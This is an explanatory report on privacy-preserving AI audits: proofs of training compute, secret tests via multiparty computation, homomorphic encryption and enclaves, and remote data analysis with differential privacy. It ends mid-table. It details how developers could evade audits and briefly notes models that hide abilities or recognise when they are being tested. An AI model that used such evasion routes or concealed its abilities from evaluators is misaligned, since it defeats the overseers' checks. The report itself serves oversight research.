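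The number of operations follows from the size of the model and the amount of text. For each token, the forward pass uses about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the backward pass uses about twice as many operations, for a total of roughly six per weight. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 million tokens at each step therefore uses about 6 × 10^18 operations per step. A million steps use about 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

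The developer would commit to a limit before training, instead of reporting this figure afterwards, and would let the auditor install taps. The proof for each step would include the running total, and a final proof of about 200 KB would combine these proofs. The regulator could then check the claim without learning the model's architecture.

A developer who wanted to hide extra computation would have to use a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. Each of these is fairly easy to detect:

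- In a model with wider layers than declared, the weights sit at different positions in the Merkle tree, so opening a single weight from the genesis proof would reveal the difference. Extra layers would produce extra traffic between machines.
- If the developer trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use documents that aren't in the committed dataset. Seven random checks would catch this with a probability of 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99%. Catching 10% extra data with the same probability would take 49 checks.
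- If the developer ran two million steps instead of one million, the taps would count about twice as many exchanges between machines as the record allows for. Comparing the two numbers doesn't even require a proof.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that checking a computation limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Guarding against every kind of cheating with 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $7 million to $14 million.

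Developers could still get around the limit. The genesis proof doesn't show where the starting weights came from, so a developer could do half of the training in secret and declare the result as its starting point. Requiring the starting weights to be generated from an agreed seed, as Choi and colleagues propose, would prevent this. The European threshold applies to cumulative training computation, so a company that did a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training would also need a proof for that phase, which the design can't yet provide. The taps cover only the cluster where the auditor installed them, so a regulator would need another way to find undeclared training elsewhere, such as the chip inspections that Shavit proposed.

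## Can an auditor test a model when both the model and the test are secret?

A test for dangerous knowledge may have to keep both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret. Multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption let the two sides run the test without revealing these to each other. By late 2026, they were fast enough for a short multiple-choice test of a model with 8 billion weights. Long written answers and most methods of looking inside a model still took far too much computation.

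### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Adding secret numbers is easy in multiparty computation, because each party adds its own shares, as in the earlier example of incident counts. Multiplication is harder. If w = w₁ + w₂ and x = x₁ + x₂, then wx includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither party can compute those terms alone.

In the early 1990s Donald Beaver found a way around this. Suppose a weight w is 6 and an input x is 5. Before the test, a dealer picks random numbers a = 2 and b = 3, computes c = ab = 6, and gives each party a share of all three. With arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits, the parties might hold:

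| | w = 6 | x = 5 | a = 2 | b = 3 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share | 71 | 48 | 90 | 45 | 31 |
| Auditor's share | 35 | 57 | 12 | 58 | 75 |

The parties subtract their shares and reveal only w − a = 4 and x − b = 2. Since w = a + 4 and x = b + 2,

wx = c + 4b + 2a + 4 × 2 = 6 + 12 + 4 + 8 = 30.

Each party can work out its part of this sum from its own shares, keeping only the last two digits. The developer gets 31 + 4 × 45 + 2 × 90 + 8 = 399, or 99, and the auditor gets 75 + 4 × 58 + 2 × 12 = 331, or 31. These are shares of 30, because 99 + 31 = 130, and the last two digits of 130 are 30.

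The auditor learns nothing about w from the 4, because a could be any number. But if the parties used the same a to hide a second weight, the difference between the two revealed numbers would be the difference between the weights. So they need a new triple (a, b, c) for each multiplication. The dealer must not collude with either side, since anyone who knows a can work out w. The parties can also make the triples together without a dealer, but this takes more computation.

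Both parties also have to send data for every multiplication. When multiplying matrices, they can avoid sending most of it by masking each whole matrix once. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices then requires revealing about 34 million masked numbers instead of 137 billion. But each layer of a model uses the previous layer's results, so the parties still have to wait for each other's messages many times per token.

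Multiplication isn't enough for steps such as comparing two numbers. *FuseFSS* (2026) handles these with function secret sharing. A dealer first gives each party a key. The parties then reveal x + r, where x is the secret value and r is a random number neither party knows, and each uses its key to turn this sum into a share of the correct result. The keys work only once and take up a lot of space. The system took 1.15 seconds in tests with BERT-base, a small language model. The projected time is 3.4 seconds on a network with a half-millisecond round trip and 9.9 seconds with a four-millisecond round trip.

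### Computing on encrypted questions

With homomorphic encryption, the auditor encrypts the questions and the developer does all the computing. The developer can read its own weights but sees the questions and answers only in encrypted form. The two sides don't need to exchange messages while the model processes a question.

A toy scheme shows why noise limits how long this can go on. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit m, the auditor adds a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number to it. To decrypt, the auditor divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

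- One encryption of 1 is 714, which is 7 × 101 + 7.
- Another is 409, which is 4 × 101 + 5.
- Their product is 292,026. Its remainder is 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd, so it correctly decrypts to 1.
- Multiplying by a third encryption of 1, with remainder 5, should give a remainder of 175. But 175 is more than 101, so the remainder is actually 74. This is even, and the result wrongly decrypts to 0.

Real schemes use far larger numbers and rely on the presumed difficulty of certain lattice problems, but they run out of room in the same way.

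Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, is to run the decryption procedure under encryption. The auditor gives the developer an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the developer runs the procedure on that copy and the noisy ciphertext. Decryption removes the old noise, but the result stays encrypted because the key was encrypted. The only noise left is what the procedure added, so the method works as long as that noise is small.

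Most recent systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of approximate decimal numbers into one ciphertext. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built a CKKS system that can do 13 multiplications in a row before it has to bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 368 milliseconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Generating one token with GPT-2 small takes 544 seconds, and nearly three-quarters of that time is spent on 1,072 bootstraps.

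CKKS can only add and multiply, so it also needs polynomial approximations of functions such as exponentials and division. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 approximates e^x well near zero. At x = 1 it gives 2.67 instead of 2.72, but at x = 8 it gives 126 instead of 2,981. A wider range of inputs requires a longer polynomial, which uses more multiplications and therefore more bootstraps. This is a problem for larger models, which tend to produce a few extreme values. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduced these extremes without retraining, partly by adding a few specially chosen tokens to the start of the prompt.

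Another solution is to switch encryption schemes for the hardest functions. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a second scheme that can look up values in an encrypted table. In the paper's tests, replacing the functions with table lookups raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by an average of 1.6%, which should have little effect on a test score. An older system that used a single, coarser table raised perplexity by 30%.

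### How long would a private test take?

The first widely noticed result for a larger model was *PUMA* (2023), which ran LLaMA-7B in about five minutes using three servers. Homomorphic encryption has also become much faster. In 2025, a system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-base on an A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran THOR's design on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) sped up text generation by storing encrypted results from earlier tokens so the server doesn't have to recompute them.

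The table gives recent results. In the homomorphic systems, the parties exchange only encrypted prompts and answers, plus keys that the client sends once.

| System | Method | Model and task | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FuseFSS* | Multiparty computation | Llama-3.1-8B, one pass over 64 tokens | 10.6 seconds, plus 6.6 to make 160 GB of keys | One RTX PRO 6000 per party |
| BumbleBee | Multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption | LLaMA-7B, one token | 832 seconds, with 5.6 GB sent | CPUs |
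| *TurboFHE* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, reading 128 tokens | 21.6 seconds | Eight RTX PRO 6000s |
| Park and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens of which the last 128 are encrypted | 85 seconds to read, then 33 per new token | Eight RTX 4090s |
| *Cachemir* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, one new token | 97 seconds | One A100 |
| *ROSETTA* | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B, one new token | 311 to 407 seconds | One A100 |
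| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic encryption, including the choice of each token | GPT-2 small | 4,630 seconds to read, then 544 per new token | One H100 |

These figures are hard to compare. Cachemir looks more than three times as fast as ROSETTA, but it took 490 to 586 seconds per token when the ROSETTA team rebuilt it in their own software. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found that only one of the 1,891 pairs had published results that were directly comparable. The other pairs differed in things such as which parties had to be trusted, how far the model was altered, or whether the timings included preparation.

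Suppose an auditor wants to test Llama-3-8B with 500 multiple-choice questions of up to 128 tokens each. The model only has to read each question and produce one token. At TurboFHE's speed, the reading would take three hours on eight GPUs, or 13 hours on one H100. With FuseFSS, 500 questions of 64 tokens would take about an hour and a half, but the dealer would have to supply 80 TB of keys. Park and colleagues' mixed prompts would also suit an auditor with long public instructions and secret questions.

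The auditor and the model's owner would both want to inspect the encryption software first. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that both could read in full. It takes about 366 seconds to process 128 tokens on one H100, nearly four times as long as TurboFHE.

Leading models are much larger. Das, Azad and Saxena found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record that had stood since 2024. They projected the costs of the fastest type of multiparty system to larger models:

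| Weights | Time per pass | Data sent per pass | Keys per pass | Time for 500 questions | Keys for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 115 seconds | 58 GB | 1.4 TB | 16 hours | 700 TB |
| 405 billion | 384 seconds | 188 GB | 4.9 TB | 53 hours | 2,450 TB |

These times leave out making and delivering the keys, and they assume a fast network. Sending 58 GB over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take 77 minutes per question. FlashProve is fast partly because each token in a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few parts of the model, but in a private test, disclosing which parts a token used could reveal something about the question.

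Long answers are a bigger obstacle. At 33 seconds per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than nine hours, and 500 such answers would take about six months on one set of eight GPUs. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering even a multiple-choice question. Tests of AI agents are even longer, and the agent has to exchange messages with other software as it works.

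*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 homomorphic encryption systems, puts the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at about four orders of magnitude. Only a fifth of the systems ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. An audit of a model redesigned to suit the encryption would not test the model the public uses.

### What if the developer cheats?

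Most of these systems assume honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Malicious parties may break the protocol in any way. Assuming honest-but-curious parties might be reasonable for a hospital that buys a service from a reputable company, but an auditor can't assume this of a developer, because the developer has an interest in the result.

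Suppose a model fails if it answers at least 100 dangerous questions correctly, and it gets 130 right. With arithmetic that keeps only the last three digits, the developer might hold 412 as its share of the score and the auditor 718, which add up to 1,130, or 130. If the developer subtracts 40 from its share before revealing it, the total becomes 1,090, the score appears to be 90, and the model passes.

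Protocols designed for malicious parties prevent this by attaching a tag to each number. The parties hold shares of the score s and of its tag, k × s, where k is a random number that neither knows. A developer who lowers s by 40 has to lower the tag by 40k. If k is chosen from the numbers below a large prime, and all the arithmetic is modulo that prime, the developer has almost no chance of guessing the right change. But the parties have to compute a tag for every number in the model's calculation as well as for the final score.

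The other common assumption, that the parties do not collude, is easier to accept here. A customer who sends shares to two servers has to trust that the operators won't combine them. In an audit, the developer and auditor can each run one server, and neither wants to give the other its secrets, but both still have to worry about the dealer.

Cheating is even simpler with homomorphic encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with the auditor's public key, so a dishonest developer could ignore the questions and send back encrypted wrong answers. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that it carried out every encrypted operation correctly, and encrypted inference takes far more operations than ordinary inference.

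Running the protocol correctly doesn't show that the developer entered the right weights, so the protocol also has to check the weights against a published commitment, as in the secret test described earlier. Hashing billions of secret weights inside a joint computation would be slow, but the parties need to do it only once per model if they keep their shares of the weights.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* describes a check that needs less computation. The user hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and already knows what scores the correct model gives for the next token after each. Because the prompt is private, the server can't tell which tokens are the check. In tests, a single step of fine-tuning changed these scores at least 40 times as much as ordinary rounding did. But the method assumes public weights, since somebody has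 to compute the correct scores in advance. A developer with secret weights could publish a list of scores and prove that each one is consistent with its commitment, but thousands of exact scores would reveal something about the weights.

A private test can also leak information or miss part of the system. The developer may be able to see how long each question is, unless the auditor pads them all to the same length. ROSETTA's security model assumes that both parties know the model's architecture, which some developers keep secret. Many companies also use separate software to block dangerous requests. That software can't read encrypted questions, so unless the parties run it inside the protocol too, the test would measure the model without its usual safeguards.

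### Do auditors need to see inside the model?

An auditor with black-box access can only send a model prompts and read its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they may never find a failure that depends on unusual wording. If they find one, the answers alone give little reliable evidence of its cause.

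White-box access lets auditors use the weights and everything computed from them. They can follow gradients to find prompts that make the model misbehave, instead of guessing. They can study or alter the model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden by safety training. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

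White-box access may not always be worth the trouble. In one task that Goyal and colleagues studied, more queries and computing power helped auditors more than seeing the model's internals. An auditor who alters activations may also cause a failure that no real prompt could. But the argument for white-box access is strong when testing for hidden abilities, because a model that refuses every question in a test may answer them once someone fine-tunes it.

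Casper and colleagues recognise that developers fear leaks, and suggest letting auditors work on the model through a controlled interface or at a secure site, without taking the weights away and backed by legal penalties. In principle, secure computation could enforce this restriction mathematically, though how practical this is depends on the method.

Activations are the easiest to use because the parties in a multiparty computation already hold shares of every one. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of something in the activations, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested. A simple probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B needs 4,096 multiplications, which is negligible next to the billions the model performs for each token. At FuseFSS's speed, running the model on 1,000 labelled examples to train the probe would take about three hours of online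 computation, and training the probe itself would add a little more. The parties could then reveal only the probe's result. But researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and each new analysis of the model's internals requires another program that both sides have to approve.

Gradients require more computation and reveal more. If a model only multiplies its input by a weight, the gradient with respect to the input is that weight. The parties should therefore keep gradients in shares and reveal only whether an attack succeeded. None of the systems in the table was measured on the backward pass, which produces gradients, but when the weights stay fixed it takes about as much computation as the forward pass. At FuseFSS's speed, one gradient for a 64-token prompt would take roughly 21 seconds.

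An attack that changes activations directly could take 500 such steps in about three hours. Finding a prompt is much slower, because text can't change by small amounts. The gradient only suggests which tokens to replace, so a typical attack tries hundreds of replacements at each step. At 500 attempts per step, 500 steps would need 250,000 forward passes, which would take about a month and use 40,000 TB of keys.

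Fine-tuning is the test that most needs secrecy on both sides, since the auditor's training examples might be instructions for making a weapon. If the parties kept the altered weights split into shares between them and then deleted the shares, neither would ever hold the dangerous model. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples of 64 tokens each, with the LoRA method described earlier, would take about two and a half days by the same rough estimate, and the parties would need over 3,000 TB of keys.

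Researchers have built homomorphic systems for fine-tuning, but mainly to protect customers' data. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, redesigned the model to suit the encryption, which rules out testing an existing model. In Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8*, the server runs the model's matrix products on encrypted data while the client updates the fine-tuning weights. An auditor acting as the client could learn the secret weights if it could decrypt the result of each product. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the results for 4,096 linearly independent inputs are enough to solve for every weight. An enclave could do the same fine-tuning with far less computation, but both sides would have to trust the hardware.

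## Are trusted enclaves good enough?

An enclave can run a secret test at close to normal speed because the chip computes on unencrypted data and relies on hardware to stop the machine's owner from accessing it. In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators were testing one of its Gemini models this way, with prompts they kept secret from Google. Enclaves are good enough for such a test if both sides trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever looks after the machine, but not if the company under audit looks after the machine and has a strong reason to cheat.

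### An audit step by step

Suppose again that a regulator has secret questions and a developer has secret weights. An audit that combined the designs of Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, would go roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions and outputs only the score. Each side works out what the program's hash should be.
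2. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the program.
3. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program itself. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
4. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the enclave can read.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurements, the public key and a random number from the side that asked for the report.
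6. Each side checks the signature, the random number and the measurements.
7. Each side uses the enclave's public key to send it the key that decrypts the weights or the questions.
8. The enclave checks the weights against the developer's published commitment and runs the test.
9. It sends out the score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights and the questions. Then it shuts down, which destroys the key that encrypted its memory.

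The signed report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the developer could show the regulator a genuine report from an enclave, pass along the public key of an ordinary computer instead, and read the regulator's questions there.

Whoever started the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers. If the developer started it, the rules should count an interrupted test as a failure.

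### Can both sides trust the code?

An attestation identifies the code that is running but doesn't show that the code is safe. If the operating system allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the check and change the program. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) warns about a similar gap in Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage their servers. Kubernetes administrators can open a command line inside a running enclave and read the data there.

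An attestation may leave out software that starts later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which two different programs on one machine had the same attestation because the chip had measured only what was present at launch. The remedy is to measure each program as it starts and release decryption keys only to the right one.

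Reading the source code doesn't help if the regulator can't confirm that the program with the measured hash was built from it. A developer who compiled the program alone could add a few lines that copy the questions out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) therefore suggests a build process that always produces an identical file from the same source, so each side can compile the source itself and compare hashes.

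Developers may also want to hide some of the code that runs a model, because it can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest that a developer could hide parts of it if the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions on an approved list. The hidden code could then multiply and add numbers in any order but could not open a network connection. An evaluator could hide its grading methods in the same way, though its list would also have to exclude any function that could encode the model's weights in the result.

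### The chain of trust

The signature in step 5 is only useful if it comes from a real chip. Schambach and colleagues describe how NVIDIA's GPUs establish this. Each GPU contains an identity key that NVIDIA vouches for with a certificate. When the GPU starts, it creates a second key for signing reports and uses the identity key to sign that one. A verifier works backwards:

- The report-signing key signed the report.
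- The GPU's identity key signed the report-signing key.
- NVIDIA's certificates vouch for the identity key, and NVIDIA has not revoked them.
- The measurements in the report match the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that GPU's software.

The processor that controls the GPU has a separate chain, which ends at Intel or AMD. An audit on a GPU therefore depends on two manufacturers, and a government that distrusts either of them will not accept the result.

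The verifier also has to trust some software without being able to check it, because manufacturers keep the lowest layers of a chip's code secret and nobody else can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same code, which makes it hard to target one victim. But if the keys in a chip leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, the chain would no longer prove anything.

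### How much slower is an enclave?

Schambach and colleagues measured the overhead on one of NVIDIA's AI chips, as did *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Their results vary widely:

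| Study | Chip | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4% to 8%, falling with more or longer requests |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 11.5% to 21.1% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 63% for one short request at a time, 35% for 64 at a time |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software, 10% to 13% for training |

Much of the variation may come from how the software uses the chip. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates as fast as usual inside an enclave, but encryption slows its communication with the processor and with other GPUs. Each command from the processor takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a program that imitated a model writing text, the processor sent 181 commands per step, and the enclave lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the processor sent all the commands in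 one bundle, a step took 2.6 milliseconds with the enclave and 2.5 without it.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. But they compared the same machine with the protection on and off, and their explanation fits the other results, in which overhead falls as the GPU does more work per command.

Even the largest of these overheads is far smaller than the overhead of proofs. A 100-hour job on an H100 would take 112 to 121 hours in the enclave that Wang and colleagues tested, whereas proving it with FlashProve would take another 7,000 to 9,500 hours. The 500-question test that would take 13 hours under homomorphic encryption would take seconds in an enclave, excluding setup.

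Model size is less of an obstacle to using enclaves than it used to be. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, while newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine running ordinary programs. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 229 billion weights across four B200 GPUs with an overhead of about 1.5%. They did not measure the overhead for models spread over several machines, as the largest models must be.

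### What evaluators have tried

In 2024, OpenMined ran a small trial with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that tests AI models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions, so neither side put a real secret into the enclave.

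With everyone on a call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Everyone could see the model's design, so approving secret code would probably take longer. Participants asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read the certificates.

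*Attestable Audits* went further in linking a test to later use. Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that publishes each signed result in a public log. A second enclave then serves the model to users and loads only weights whose hash matches the log. Every answer comes with an attestation that ties it to the audited weights and their score. If the hardware is sound, this does the same job as a proof of inference with far less computation.

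They built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. The prototype had no GPU, so it was slow:

| | Enclave, no GPU | Same number of cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

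Most of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes about nine minutes, compared with more than nine hours for Park and colleagues' homomorphic system on a model of similar size.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model to four bits per weight to save memory. Their system can attest that the compressed copy came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. The copy scored 51.4% on general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the GPU. An enclave with a modern GPU would not need to compress a model this small.

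The Google pilot was the first of these trials in which both sides had something to lose. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, ran on one H100 in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, drawn from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so the full set of answers left the enclave, not just a score.

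Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's software because some of it was proprietary code that would have taken too much work to replace, but AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

Google therefore supplied the model, the machine it ran on and the check on that machine. AVERI had good protection against its prompts accidentally entering Google's training data, a common problem with secret benchmarks, but much less against Google deliberately trying to read them.

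### Enclaves as a product

Companies are also using enclaves to sell AI services, mostly to reassure customers that nobody will read their data. Google uses them in Private AI Compute, which processes data from phone apps. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's technical brief of November 2025 describes enclaves on AMD processors and on Google's own AI chips. A machine receives its credentials only if its attestation matches Google's "internal reference values", so Google controls this check too. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days on a review of the system and its public report. The review excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps.

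Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has sold a similar service since 16 September 2026 as part of Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated copy of its models. According to Cohere, neither it nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The attestation goes to a service run by Intel. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* calls this service independent, and it is independent of Cohere, but where the processor is also Intel's, Intel is checking its own chip. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak anything. Until then, customers can verify which software is running but can't read all of it.

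Two other projects have not reached that stage. Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic published a reference design in June 2025, though noze quotes Anthropic calling it "just a sketch". The design is meant to protect both users' data and the model's weights, which stay encrypted until a key server checks the enclave's attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also raise the possibility of generating the key inside the enclave for models dangerous enough to attract spies from the most capable states. Such models could even be trained in an enclave, so that the developer could never copy the weights.

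In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to an enclave that meets them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, but the public demonstration uses made-up attestations and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but don't test the hardware.

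If private AI clouds become common, auditors could use the same machines. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027.

### When the audited company owns the machine

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server can defeat the leading enclaves from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's position that its enclaves are not meant to withstand such attacks. AMD (2025) plans no fix, for the same reason. NVIDIA's description of the H100's protection, which noze quotes, also excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks".

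That position is reasonable for most cloud customers. The cloud company guards its buildings and would lose far more business from a scandal than it could gain from one customer's files. But an AI developer that runs an audit in its own data centre can have the machine to itself for months, and billions of dollars may depend on the result.

A developer that defeated the enclave could read the regulator's questions. If it also obtained the chip's signing key, it could sign a report for a test that never took place, with any score it liked. The regulator would probably not notice, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who stole the key, as Pogorelec points out. A zero-knowledge proof of the score doesn't have this weakness, since it is equally convincing whoever owns the machine.

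The obvious remedy is to put the machine in a building that neither side controls. Then the developer also has to worry about leaks, and it has more to lose than the regulator. The regulator can write new questions if the old ones leak, but nobody can recall stolen weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different manufacturers, but they note that this protects the result and weakens secrecy. Suppose each of two enclaves has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If the regulator accepts a score only when both agree, the chance that someone can fake it falls to 0.25%. But a leak from either enclave would expose the weights or the questions, and the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%. The weaknesses found in the 2025 research affected all the leading manufacturers, so the two risks may not be independent.

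A regulator could also spot-check the enclave with proofs. The enclave would publish a commitment to all the model's answers along with the score, and the developer would have to prove that a random sample of them came from the model. If the developer had faked 10% of the answers, 30 proofs would expose it about 96% of the time. The developer would see those 30 questions, so the regulator would have to replace them before the next audit.

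## How can outsiders study private data without receiving it?

A secret test shows how a model behaves when someone is testing it, but to learn what it does with real users, outsiders need the developer's records, such as usage logs, incident reports and training data. Social media companies hold similar records of what their recommendation systems show people. Researchers can study such records without receiving a copy by sending their code to the data and getting back only an approved answer. Two companies voluntarily let outside researchers do this in a pilot that ended in 2023. European law now lets regulators order large platforms to open their internal data to researchers, but regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

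### Sending the code to the data

This method is known as remote data science. OpenMined's free software for it, PySyft, runs on a server that the data's owner controls. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how a study works:

1. The owner loads the real records onto the server and gives the researcher mock data, which has the same columns but usually invented values.
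2. The researcher writes the analysis and tries it out on the mock data.
3. The researcher sends the owner the code and explains what question it answers.
4. The owner reads the code and approves or refuses it.
5. The server runs approved code on the real records, and the researcher receives only the result.

In step 4 the owner has to make sure the code returns a statistic and not the records. This can take some care, since a program could calculate an average and hide part of somebody's message in the last few decimal places.

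Mock data can also mislead the researcher. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's mock data followed a bell curve with few outliers, while the real data had long tails and many outliers. Analyses that worked on the mock data had problems on the real data, and the researchers had to send further requests to find out what the real data looked like. More realistic mock data would have helped, but it would also have revealed more about the real records.

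The researcher also can't tell whether the server holds all the real records. Beers and Toner suggest later versions could stop an owner from deleting logs before an audit. A daily commitment to the logs would expose later deletions, but not records the owner left out from the start.

### Why a correct answer can leak

Two correct answers that name no one can together reveal a person's private data. Suppose a researcher asks how many of a firm's staff have consulted a chatbot about addiction treatment, and the answer is 34. The researcher then asks how many staff other than the finance director have done so, and the answer is 33. Together, the answers show that the finance director did. A data owner who reviewed the two questions separately might approve both, especially if they came from different researchers.

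Differential privacy limits how much published results reveal about any one person by adding random noise to each answer. The noise is large enough that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε.

For counts, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The probability density of noise x is

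(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b),

where b, the scale, is also the average size of the noise. The rule for choosing it is b = Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the true answer. One person changes a count of people by at most 1, so a count released at ε = 0.5 gets noise of scale 1/0.5 = 2.

If the server publishes 36, the true count is either 34, with noise of 2, or 33, with noise of 3. The probability densities of these noise values are (1/4) × e^(−1) = 0.092 and (1/4) × e^(−1.5) = 0.056, so the first is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times the second. No other published figure would give a larger ratio, because changing the true count by 1 changes |x|/b by at most 1/2. Someone who already knew about the other staff, and thought there was a 50% chance that the director had asked, could become at most 62% sure.

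At this scale, the published figure is within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time, which is too rough for a count of 34. Differential privacy is also poorly suited to incident records because the developer may want to hide the total itself.

The noise must also grow if one person can appear in the data many times. If the researcher counts messages instead of people, and each person may have sent up to 50, Δ is 50 and the scale rises to 100. Training data has the same problem, since one author may have written thousands of the documents.

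### The privacy budget

Noise gives less protection when a researcher can repeat a query. Someone who asked for the same count 100 times, with new noise each time, could average the answers. This would cut the typical error from 2 to about 0.2, which is small enough to tell a count of 34 from 33.

Owners therefore set a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε of all the answers. Four answers at ε = 0.5 use up a budget of 2, and the software then refuses further questions. The researcher can ask more questions with the same budget by accepting more noise in each answer:

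| Counts released | ε for each | Noise scale | Range that holds 95% of errors |
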